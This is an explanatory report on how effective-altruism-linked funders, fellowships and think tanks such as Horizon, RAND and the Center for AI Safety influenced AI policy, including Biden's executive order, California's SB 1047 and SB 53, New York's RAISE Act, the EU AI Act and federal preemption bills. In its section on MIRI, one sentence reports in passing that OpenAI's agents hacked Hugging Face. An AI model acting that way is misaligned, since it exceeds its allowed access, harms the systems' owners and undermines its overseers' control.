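Most fellows earned a base salary of $105,000 in 2023. Zwetsloot said then that Horizon should not pay so much that it attracted people who would never accept a government salary afterwards. The new programme makes that harder to avoid, because the main federal pay scale ends just under $200,000 and many of the programme's senior fellows would have to take a pay cut to stay in government.

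Horizon reports, in the notice that Binghamton University posted, that over 90 percent of its alumni have moved into full-time jobs in policy and government. That figure includes policy jobs outside government. Alumni employers include the State Department, the Department of War and a federal commission on biotechnology. A think-tank placement can also lead to a government one. A 2025 fellow profiled in Georgetown University's *Horizon Fellow Brian O’Neil (’25) Enters the Policy World* was due to start at the Council on Strategic Risks and then move to the executive branch. It is harder to say how many alumni would have entered government anyway. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which recommends Horizon to donors, reports that the fellows it interviewed credited the programme with affecting their decision, but says it is too early to judge the effect on careers.

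### What fellows may do

Fellows do much the same work as other staff. In describing the programme, Open Philanthropy mentioned drafting legislation and educating members of Congress on technology. The host directs and supervises the work. Horizon says it takes no policy positions, does not steer fellows towards particular offices, and turns down money from donors who want to influence specific policy outcomes.

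Charities face limits on lobbying, but a fellow who drafts a bill at a senator's request is working for the senator, so the drafting does not normally count as lobbying by Horizon. Under House ethics guidance, offices should not give fellows work that would benefit their sponsor. That rule is easy to apply when a chemical company lends an engineer to a committee writing chemical rules, but much harder when a foundation wants no contract or tax break and funds fellows because it believes AI is dangerous.

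Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, would go further and keep fellows away from any issue on which their funder has policy interests. That would remove the conflict of interest, but it would also bar AI experts from working on AI and apply to many other programmes. The U.S. Senate's *Congressional Fellowships and Internships* (2026) lists Horizon alongside programmes from the Geological Society of America, a veterans' group and a foundation for Indian diaspora studies.

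Horizon copied a well-established model in which outsiders pay for congressional staff who do substantive work on technology bills. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has sent scientists to work in Congress since 1973, and scientific societies pay for many of them. TechCongress, founded by former House staffer Travis Moore, has placed 140 technologists in congressional offices, according to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026). One of them worked in the Speaker's office and helped write an antitrust report on digital markets. Another helped a Senate committee with proposals to renew a multibillion-dollar research programme for small businesses.

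Unlike a geological society that sponsors fellows, Horizon has received much of its money from one donor, who has strong views about the subject its fellows work on. The society's members presumably also favor laws that help geologists, but they disagree about many things, and few of them have invested in a company that a fellow's committee may regulate.

### What Politico and the Washington Examiner found

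Most people in Washington first heard of Horizon from Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023). Politico found Horizon fellows working on AI or biosecurity for Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators closest to Majority Leader Chuck Schumer on AI legislation. Another fellow had joined Senator Richard Blumenthal's office straight from OpenAI, when Blumenthal was proposing licences for companies that build advanced AI. Photographs showed at least two fellows at Schumer's closed meeting of senators, researchers and technology executives.

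These placements are well documented, and in October 2023 they were remarkable for an organisation barely a year old, but it is less clear what the fellows worked on. Young's office said its fellow had little to do with AI policy, Heinrich's said senior aides always supervised its fellow, and Blumenthal's would not say whether its fellow was working on the licensing plan. The Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow had worked mostly on the CHIPS and Science Act and had since joined the staff.

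The critics Politico quoted went beyond these facts. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote the Biden White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, accused the network of "planting various people in various places". David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the House's outside ethics office, suspected that the money was paid through Horizon to hide its source. He asked readers to imagine the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC paying for foreign policy staff through a supposedly independent foundation. The comparison is a good argument for disclosure, but it is weak evidence that the source was being hidden, because Open Philanthropy had published the seed grant and the first fellows' names.

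Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that the funder had played no active part in screening, training or placing fellows, even while Horizon was getting started. He called the idea that money motivated Open Philanthropy or its grantees "misguided". He would not say how much it had spent on the fellows since the first grant. Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked what share of Horizon's funding still came from Open Philanthropy.

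Two years later, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. It also identified fellows at the White House, the Defense and Commerce departments and the conservative Heritage Foundation. It focused on export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to China and which many effective altruists support. Horizon's profiles credited a fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee with work "supporting export controls" and another with researching the controls at the Commerce Department bureau that runs them. Both received offers to stay in government.

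The Examiner also noted that Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had hosted a fellow and then introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones. His office did not respond when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill. The timing suggests a connection but does not establish one, since Banks was already a China hawk and many senators without a fellow wanted the same thing. Congress left the act out of the final defence bill.

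A source close to Horizon told the Examiner that fellows disagree about export controls and effective altruism, and some have published essays against apocalyptic claims about AI. Horizon is therefore unlikely to give its fellows instructions, but the programme could still attract mostly people who are worried about AI, along with some sceptics.

### From a RAND grant to an executive order

Think tanks give funders a more direct way to influence rules, because their staff can propose wording under their own names. RAND, which has advised the US government since the 1940s, is the best example. Jason Matheny, who became its president in 2022, had founded CSET and then worked on technology and national security in Biden's White House. Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND scientist, had worked with him at the White House.

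In April 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million to spend at Matheny's discretion, and he put it into a policy training programme and a research fund. Politico reported another $10 million for biosecurity in May. A further $10.5 million followed in October, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023). If these were three separate gifts, as their different sizes and purposes suggest, RAND received $26 million that year.

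On 19 April 2023 Alstott emailed a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI to people in the Omidyar Network, another philanthropic group. He wrote that he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties, described it as "not a RAND report" and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND confirmed the email and said the draft was not yet final. This email seems to be the strongest support for the critics' worry about hidden lobbying. But the April gift probably did not buy the proposal, because Alstott had already shown it to dozens of people by 19 April. The funder was more likely backing someone whose views it already liked.

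President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Days earlier, Matheny had told a RAND meeting that its analysis had "informed" a major executive action due the following week. According to a letter that Senator Ted Cruz sent Matheny, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published, Politico later reported that Alstott and other RAND staff had given the White House substantial written drafts, particularly for section 4, on safety. A RAND spokesperson had described its contribution more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions. RAND told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order, which does not rule out a role for his staff.

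Section 4 required companies to tell the government when they were training very large models, how they protected them and how they performed in safety tests. Until the Commerce Department set a lasting definition, the requirement covered any model trained with more than 10^26 calculations. A common rule of thumb estimates the calculations needed to train a language model:

training calculations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

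Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. A model with a trillion parameters would cross the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. In 2023 no model was known to have had that much training, so at first the rule required nothing of smaller companies. A lower threshold of 10^23 applied to models trained mainly on biological sequences, which fits RAND's interest in engineered pandemics.

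Cruz wrote that the order contained all six of the recommendations Alstott had made to a Senate subcommittee that September. This is decent evidence of influence, and stronger than Cruz's evidence about motive. (His letter also wrongly calls Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of OpenAI and Anthropic.) But the White House had spent months drafting the order and had already obtained voluntary safety commitments from leading AI companies in July, so some of the six may have been planned before Alstott testified. The order also created a duty to report, which is far weaker than the licences Alstott and Matheny wanted.

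It also did not last. The Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but never finished it, and President Trump revoked the whole order, which RAND had helped with, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Good Ventures continued to fund RAND, giving it $2.5 million more in May 2025.

A second route was hiring. Matheny brought Ben Buchanan from CSET into the White House under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a 1970 law that lets agencies borrow experts from universities and nonprofits. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and the government reimbursed it every month, so taxpayers bore the cost, unlike in a typical Horizon placement. Buchanan later helped design the limits on chip exports to China, which Anthropic supports.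 He told the Examiner that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. He also pointed out that Trump has used the same law to hire AI experts.

### Disputes over the US AI Safety Institute

Biden's order also led to the US AI Safety Institute, a small body at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that would test advanced models. Within weeks, the institute drew objections from Congress. NIST staff told House Science Committee aides on 2 November that they planned to fund AI safety research at two outside groups, apparently without a competition. They did not mention the plan at a public session that month or at a December briefing for congressional staff. Six leaders of the committee and its subcommittees, three from each party, then wrote to NIST to object, according to *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance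 of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), from Rep. Valerie Foushee's office.

The letter did not name the two groups. *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* cites two anonymous sources who identified one of them as RAND. The committee would neither confirm nor deny this, but one of the letter's footnotes cited a RAND study of AI and biological weapons as an example of research without academic peer review. NIST replied that it was considering a competitive process and had not made any decisions.

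In February 2024, three of the six lawmakers asked for another $10 million for the institute, according to *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (2024), from Rep. Haley Stevens's office. Their request suggests that the letter was not the revolt against effective altruism that some reports described. They wanted the institute to exist and to award its grants openly, and their objection to how it awarded them is valid whoever the grantee's donors are.

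The next dispute was over Paul Christiano, whom the Commerce Department made the institute's head of AI safety in April 2024. He had helped invent the standard method of training chatbots on human ratings, advised Open Philanthropy, and served as a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Before the appointment, press reports quoted anonymous NIST employees who feared that his ties to effective altruism would damage the agency's reputation for objectivity. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* presented him as predicting a "50/50" chance of AI wiping out humanity, but a post reproduced in the article contains a narrower claim, about what happens once AI reaches human level.

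Christiano was plainly qualified, and an alarming forecast should not disqualify someone from a safety institute any more than an optimistic one should. The better objection came from an AI policy professional, who complained that people focused on existential risk had no benchmarks, which matters at NIST because its work is measurement. But Christiano was among the people trying to fix that, having founded the research group that produced the evaluator METR.

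In May 2025 the Republican and Democratic leaders of the House committee on competition with China asked the Trump administration to give the AI Safety Institute a larger role, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *House China Committee Urges Commerce Department to Expand AI Safety Institute's Role* (2025). That committee has hosted Horizon fellows, but nobody has shown that any of them worked on the request, and its leaders already considered Chinese AI a threat. Less than two weeks later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It kept testing models for national security risks.

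Demand for AI specialists has since grown under a president whose officials attack the movement. Horizon Launchpad's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*, written for people considering the rapid response fellowship, describes a new executive order and a presidential memorandum on AI security, and places White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles at the centre of the response. Horizon can place fellows only in offices that want them, so the administration presumably has its own reasons for wanting this work done.

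### The British route

In Britain, people who feared catastrophe from AI reached government mainly by being hired into it. Rishi Sunak's government created a taskforce on advanced AI in 2023 and made Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, its chair. Hogarth had just warned in the Financial Times against a race to "God-like AI". Christiano sat on the taskforce's advisory board. That November, Sunak hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the US and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. Leading companies made a voluntary agreement to let governments test new models before release.

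The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, and in February 2025 the Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute, with more emphasis on crime and national security. Politico claimed in 2023 that researchers affiliated with effective altruism "largely dominate" British efforts to regulate advanced AI, but gave no names or numbers. People with ties to the movement were prominent, but ministers chose them and taxpayers paid them, so a donor had less influence over them than over a fellow whose salary it funded.

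Money can still matter after someone leaves government. Geoffrey Irving was the British institute's chief scientist, and his new organisation, Resolution, has received Coefficient's largest AI safety grant. Nothing suggests that the prospect of a grant affected his decisions in government. But officials who know that one funder dominates their field may be reluctant to offend it, and British rules on jobs after public service were written more for companies than for charities.

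### How to tell influence from access

Working in a senator's office gives a fellow the chance to change policy, but showing that they did requires evidence of an outcome that would have been different without them.

Influence is easiest to check in the text of orders and bills. If the White House's drafts of section 4 became public, a reader could see which provisions appeared only after RAND sent its wording. A match between testimony and the final order is not enough to show influence, because both could reflect an idea already in circulation. Comparable evidence for Horizon would be a bill whose drafts changed after a fellow joined the office, along with emails showing who wrote the change.

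Fellows' effect on votes is harder to measure, because offices that ask for an AI fellow already care about AI. Comparing them with offices that never wanted one would mostly measure that interest. Since most Horizon fellows turn down some offers, a researcher could make a better comparison between the offices that got a fellow and those the same fellow turned down. But the Examiner counted only 15 congressional placements, and Congress has held few votes on AI, so even a sizeable effect might not show up.

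Disagreements between a funder and the people it pays would be even more revealing. If a fellow helped a senator weaken a safety bill and the funder kept paying for the programme, that would be good evidence of independence. It would suggest the opposite if such fellows stopped getting placements. No public case settles the question.

In 2023, Matheny and Alstott at RAND and Paul Scharre at the Center for a New American Security, another Open Philanthropy grantee, favoured licensing advanced AI. Anthropic's Jack Clark opposed licensing that June because it looked like "picking winners". Matheny kept recommending it around the time he became a trustee of Anthropic's trust. This counts against the theory that the think tanks were doing Anthropic's bidding, though OpenAI's Sam Altman did want licences. It does not count in the same way against the theory that they were doing Open Philanthropy's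 bidding, because Levine defended rules aimed at the largest developers, and the funder and its grantees agreed on that point.

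## Which laws has the movement campaigned for, and with what success?

Groups with money or staff from effective altruism have helped the European Union and at least two US states pass laws that make the largest AI developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Congress has passed nothing comparable. The groups' other main success came as part of a much larger alliance, which stopped Congress from overriding state AI laws.

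CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank study of state bills up to June 2026, found that the strictest bills had failed, while modest ones close to existing industry practice became law. Passing laws that companies find acceptable is useful, but it is weak evidence that the movement has power over them.

### Why funders preferred to work quietly

For years AI safety advocates mostly talked to researchers, executives and officials. One reason was fear that if the public and rival governments learned how powerful AI might become, they might race to build it. This worry was reasonable, since Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* helped inspire the founding of OpenAI, as Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* points out. Advocates also feared that if they campaigned on jobs or surveillance, legislators would deal with those problems and neglect the risk of extinction.

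Legal limits on lobbying by charities also encouraged the movement to work quietly. Quiet work takes few people, as when RAND helped with Joe Biden's executive order on AI. But few voters had heard of the order, and Donald Trump suffered no visible political harm from revoking it.

PauseAI, a protest group founded in 2023, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) reject the quiet approach mainly because they want an international halt to advanced AI development. Modest rules on testing and disclosure are progress if such measures can make advanced AI safe, but MIRI's leaders think nobody knows how to control a superintelligent system and that researchers won't find out in time. On that view, a company that publishes its safety plan is as dangerous as before, and only a halt would help. Governments are unlikely to try to impose one on some of the world's richest companies without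 strong public support. In 2024 MIRI moved its main effort from research to public persuasion, and in September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

The book persuaded at least one legislator, Representative Greg Casar of Texas, according to Mowshowitz's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*. In September 2026, Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new federal agency exists. Soares used to struggle to get meetings in Congress. That autumn, at least six members joined a meeting he had arranged with a single representative and asked how much time was left. But by then OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon had resigned from his AI research job with a public warning, which made politicians look for an answer that MIRI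 already had.

Public support is also shallower than headline polls suggest. In an AP-NORC survey in September 2026, 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. But around the same time, the pollster David Shor found that AI ranked only 22nd of 39 issues in importance to voters, even after a sharp rise.

Some newer campaigners want public pressure for reasons more to do with corporate power. *I was Zohran’s campaign manager* (themayadecline, 2026) argues that any rule strong enough to reduce existential risk will also reduce profits, so advocates should not expect OpenAI or Anthropic to be allies when it matters. The writer ran Zohran Mamdani's general-election campaign for mayor of New York and now advises Guardrails Alliance, a political group. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about who should lead.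 The argument is convincing for a halt but less so for modest laws, since Anthropic's support helped California pass one.

### Letters, newsrooms and street protest

Open letters are the movement's best-known public tactic. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute called on companies to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. More than 30,000 people signed, but no leading company paused. Two months later the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that the risk of extinction from AI should have the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of professors signed, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

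The extinction statement proposed no policy, which made it easy for competing executives to sign. It also committed them to nothing, and OpenAI opposed California's main AI safety bill in 2024. Still, the statement made the subject respectable, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it in her annual address in September 2023.

Funders have also paid for journalism. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, whose backers have included Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute, gives early-career reporters a stipend and places them in newsrooms such as Time. The newsrooms supervise the reporters' work, as host offices in Congress do with Horizon's fellows. Funders can therefore increase AI coverage without choosing its content, though an editor short of money may cover AI more than readers would like.

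Coalitions with other interests came later. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) lists the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and PauseAI alongside the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Progressive Democrats of America. These groups disagree on many issues, but signing a declaration doesn't require them to share staff, budgets or other positions.

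Street protests have stayed small. Transformer estimated that between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people joined a March 2026 march on Anthropic's San Francisco office. It described the demands as hedged, such as asking chief executives to pause if all the others did. In April a man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house. He had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over about two years, and PauseAI condemned the attack. Protest groups cannot vet everyone who joins a public forum, but the link gave cautious funders another reason not to support them.

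A new group called Irreplaceable has launched a seven-figure campaign to halt all frontier AI development, modelled on the nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Its director, Phil Aroneanu, wants a pause partly because Congress is slow and would need the time to write good laws.

### California's SB 1047

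In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, the most ambitious AI safety bill an American legislature has passed. In its final form it covered models that took more than 10^26 calculations and over $100 million of computing to train. It aimed to prevent "critical harm", which meant mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from, for example, a biological weapon, an attack on critical infrastructure or a crime the model committed with little human supervision. Developers would have had to:

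- write a safety plan, protect the model from theft and build in a way to shut it down completely before training it;
- test whether it could cause critical harm, and hold it back if an unreasonable risk remained;
- hire an outside auditor every year from 2026;
- report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours;
- leave employees free to report dangers to the authorities.

If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, a court could fine the developer up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, and up to 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model that took $100 million of computing to train, the maximum fines were $10 million and then $30 million.

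In California, outside groups can formally sponsor a bill, helping to write it and find votes for it. SB 1047 had three sponsors. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund was the political arm of a charity that had received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy. Encode Justice was a youth group that had worked on algorithmic bias and whose early backers included the Omidyar Network. Economic Security Project Action, linked to the Facebook co-founder Chris Hughes, campaigned on cash benefits and monopolies. Only the Action Fund had an obvious financial tie to effective altruism. Its head, Dan Hendrycks, also owned part of an AI safety start-up, Gray Swan, and gave up the stake after critics said the bill's audit requirement could bring the company business.

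In August Wiener removed a proposed state agency from the bill and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. Anthropic, which had asked for both changes, then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta remained opposed, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress, who feared the bill would drive away developers. Elon Musk supported it.

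The state Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May. The Assembly passed an amended version 48 to 16 in late August, and nine senators voted against that version when it returned to the Senate. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill took no account of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

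The first objection is a reason to regulate more models, and Newsom signed a law with the same 10^26 threshold a year later, so the threshold was probably not why he vetoed the earlier bill. The later law dropped the duty to hold back a dangerous model, the provision companies had fought hardest.

### What survived in California, New York and Illinois

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. One of the group's leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047. The group recommended more disclosure, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, and Wiener wrote a new bill, SB 53, along those lines. Encode and Economic Security Project Action sponsored it with a newer group, the Secure AI Project. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and Newsom signed it in September 2025.

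New York's RAISE Act took a similar path. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk and set fines of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December only after legislators agreed to replace much of the text with language close to California's.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
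| Who has the main duties | Developers of models above 10^26 calculations and $100 million | Developers of models above 10^26 calculations, with revenue over $500 million | The same as SB 53 |
| Safety plan | Required | Required | Required |
| Duty to hold back a dangerous model | Yes | No | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
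| Largest fine | 10 percent of training cost, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, SB 53's largest fine is 0.2 percent of a year's sales. The law has some force because a company breaks it by ignoring its own published plan, and employees can report the violation, but the company chooses what the plan contains.

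Illinois brought back one of the lost provisions in SB 315, which passed in spring 2026 and requires audits of whether a company is following its own safety framework. An auditor can therefore catch a company for skipping a test only if the company had promised to run it.

Passing such laws has been harder in Republican states. Utah's HB 286, written by the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia, would have required safety plans from large developers and child-protection plans for popular chatbots. A House committee approved it without dissent. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the White House told the state Senate's majority leader it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then failed. Fiefia later unseated a senator with 69.5 percent of the primary vote, and *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead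 on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he will try again in the coming session.

### General-purpose models in the EU AI Act

The Future of Life Institute had more opportunity to influence the European Union's AI Act because it started early. The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by intended use, with strict rules for uses such as hiring or medical devices. A general-purpose model had no single intended use, so its developer might escape most duties, while a small company that built a hiring tool on it would face them in full. The institute lobbied in Brussels to put duties on the developers of such models.

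In 2022 EU governments added general-purpose systems to their version of the AI Act. ChatGPT's release that November made the original draft's omission of these systems obvious. A year later France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding rules for these models with codes of conduct, partly to protect European developers such as Mistral. The final deal in December 2023 kept binding rules.

Under the Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 calculations is presumed to pose a "systemic risk". Its developer must test it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The threshold is a tenth of California's, so it covers smaller models. These duties have applied since August 2025.

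The institute can fairly claim to have raised the problem before most politicians saw it, but ChatGPT probably did more to get the rules passed. Smaller European companies also had their own reasons to want the duties placed on the big developers.

### The fights over preemption

Congress can override state AI laws. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on them, which the Senate removed on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. That margin overstates the opposition, because the moratorium's supporters also voted to remove it once they knew they had lost. Groups worried about existential risk lobbied against the moratorium, but so did Republican governors, dozens of state attorneys general, child-safety campaigners and musicians. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who led the final vote to remove it, wanted to protect her state's law against AI imitations of singers.

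Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that a second attempt, in the defence bill for fiscal 2026, also failed. Trump then tried without Congress, issuing an executive order on 11 December 2025 that told the attorney general to form a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws the administration found onerous. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

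Neither document repealed a state law, and the privacy group EPIC argues that the president has no power to do so. The pressure may still have influenced Colorado. The state faced lawsuits over its AI Act from the Justice Department and Musk's company xAI, and it rewrote the act in May before any court ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The new version dropped many of the testing requirements.

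### Why the Obernolte–Trahan bill split safety advocates

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It offered safety advocates more than any state had. AI companies with over $500 million in revenue would have to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The auditors would judge whether a company's precautions were adequate, while Illinois checks only whether a company keeps its promises. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing body, would get $100 million a year.

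In return, states could not regulate how companies develop AI models for three years, though they could still regulate how people use them.

Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that this divided people with similar goals. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment considered the trade worthwhile because he thought the country urgently needed federal staff and auditors who understand frontier AI, and that waiting for a better bill would waste time. The Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best federal attempt yet but opposed passing it without narrower preemption and stronger federal powers. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* reports that Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called restricting states "a generational mistake". The AFL-CIO,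 the largest American union federation, and 203 state legislators from 42 states also opposed preemption.

Someone who expects dangerous AI soon could support or oppose the draft. If dangerous AI is three years away, federal audits are needed now, but a three-year freeze on state laws would also cover the whole period that matters. The choice depends more on whether one trusts Congress to update the law. Supporters of state action can point out that states had passed several AI safety laws while Congress had passed none, but supporters of the draft can reply that no state has a body able to test frontier models for national security risks.

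The sponsors spent seven weeks revising the draft and introduced the safety part on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act. The only new duties it would stop states from imposing on developers are those on risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting. This narrow limit won over the consumer group Public Knowledge, which had opposed the draft, according to *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*, from Lori Trahan's office. The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, as Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains.

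Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". Trahan, a sponsor of the bill, published his praise alongside that of other groups in *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. Sponsors tend to pick favourable quotations, but several of these included reservations. Encode said important issues remained, and the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready.

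ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* has the fullest list of objections. States would lose their powers at once, while the new audit industry would take years to set up. The bill drops the three-year limit on preemption, so its narrower ban would be permanent. Companies would still decide for themselves whether the benefits of releasing a risky model outweigh the dangers. The bill also omits the draft's protection for whistleblowers. The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that an employee could be fired for reporting a danger through the bill's confidential channel. It also notes that the sponsor's summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as laws the bill would displace. ARI's objection to the timing seems the most serious, and Congress could easily meet it by delaying preemption until the auditors are working.

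The Democrats' victory in the November elections changed the negotiations. On 19 November Trahan proposed "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override only weaker state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). This would give most safety advocates what they wanted, but it would remove the industry's main reason to accept the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him.

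Obernolte told a conference in September that he hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). AP found that lawmakers still had not agreed on preemption by 4 December. The bill expires when the current Congress ends in early January, so its supporters will then have to reintroduce it. Democrats will hold at least 56 Senate seats, so they would need up to four Republicans to overcome a filibuster and many more to override a veto. Ted Cruz, a leading Republican critic of AI regulation, says he hopes the parties can find common ground on catastrophic risk (WFTV, *Senator proposes select committee on AI*).

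### How Humans First came apart

Safety groups have courted conservatives partly to win Republican votes, but this can go wrong, as it did with Humans First. Humans First grew out of a project at the Center for AI Safety. Incorporation records list the center's staff as the group's first employees, and the center lent it money to start, according to Townhall's *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* (2026), a hostile account that relies on reporting by Fox News and NBC.

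Humans First was meant to bring left and right together. In March 2026 dozens of people met in a New York church hall, among them Joe Allen, an associate of Steve Bannon, and Jeremy Ornstein, known for his work in the climate group Sunrise Movement. A month later Humans First announced that it would work only with conservatives, under Amy Kremer, who had helped organise Trump's rally on 6 January 2021. Its progressive staff would leave to form their own group. Kremer says in the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) that the joint project sounded good but could not work in practice, because left and right use different language and organise differently.

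In May more than 60 Trump supporters, including Bannon, signed a letter from the new version of Humans First asking the president to have the most powerful models examined and approved before release. Trump signed an order for voluntary testing about two weeks later, though Transformer credits that order to Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and other officials. The group's July protests against data centers drew few people, and a branch of the Illinois Green Party helped organise one near Chicago. In October the group published an "America First AI Policy" that includes export controls and visa restrictions (Gold, 2026, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*). The visa restrictions are odd for a project from a movement whose donors have funded work to expand skilled immigration.

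Critics on the right call Humans First "astroturf", a fake grassroots campaign. The Dossier, a hostile newsletter, says the Center for AI Safety has received more than $12 million from Dustin Moskovitz's grantmaker and that both sides of the split belong to one donor network. Kremer replied that she had taken no money from Moskovitz and that he had not funded the center for several years. Both accounts of the money can be true, because Humans First received a start-up loan from the center, which Moskovitz once supported. But nobody has shown that he or the center directs what Kremer says, and the visa policy suggests they don't.

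The founders made two mistakes. They relied on one organisation to speak to audiences that distrust each other, when the unions and churches behind the Pro-Human declaration could each speak to their own members. They also let opponents reveal the center's role, so a real conservative campaign now has to spend its time denying that it is a front.

### Wins, losses and pending bills

| Measure | Result by December 2026 | The movement's part | Other forces at work |
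|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models | In force since August 2025 | Early lobbying by the Future of Life Institute | ChatGPT's release; smaller companies that wanted duties on big developers |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Center for AI Safety's political arm co-sponsored it | Opposition from AI companies and senior Democrats |
| California SB 53 | Law | Safety groups co-sponsored it | Newsom's expert group; Anthropic's support |
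| New York RAISE Act | Law, after heavy amendment | Safety groups supported it | Hochul's wish to match California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Passed in 2026 | Revived the audits that safety groups wanted | Laws in two other states to build on |
| Federal moratorium on state AI laws | Failed twice in 2025 | One part of a broad opposition | Governors, attorneys general, child-safety groups, musicians |
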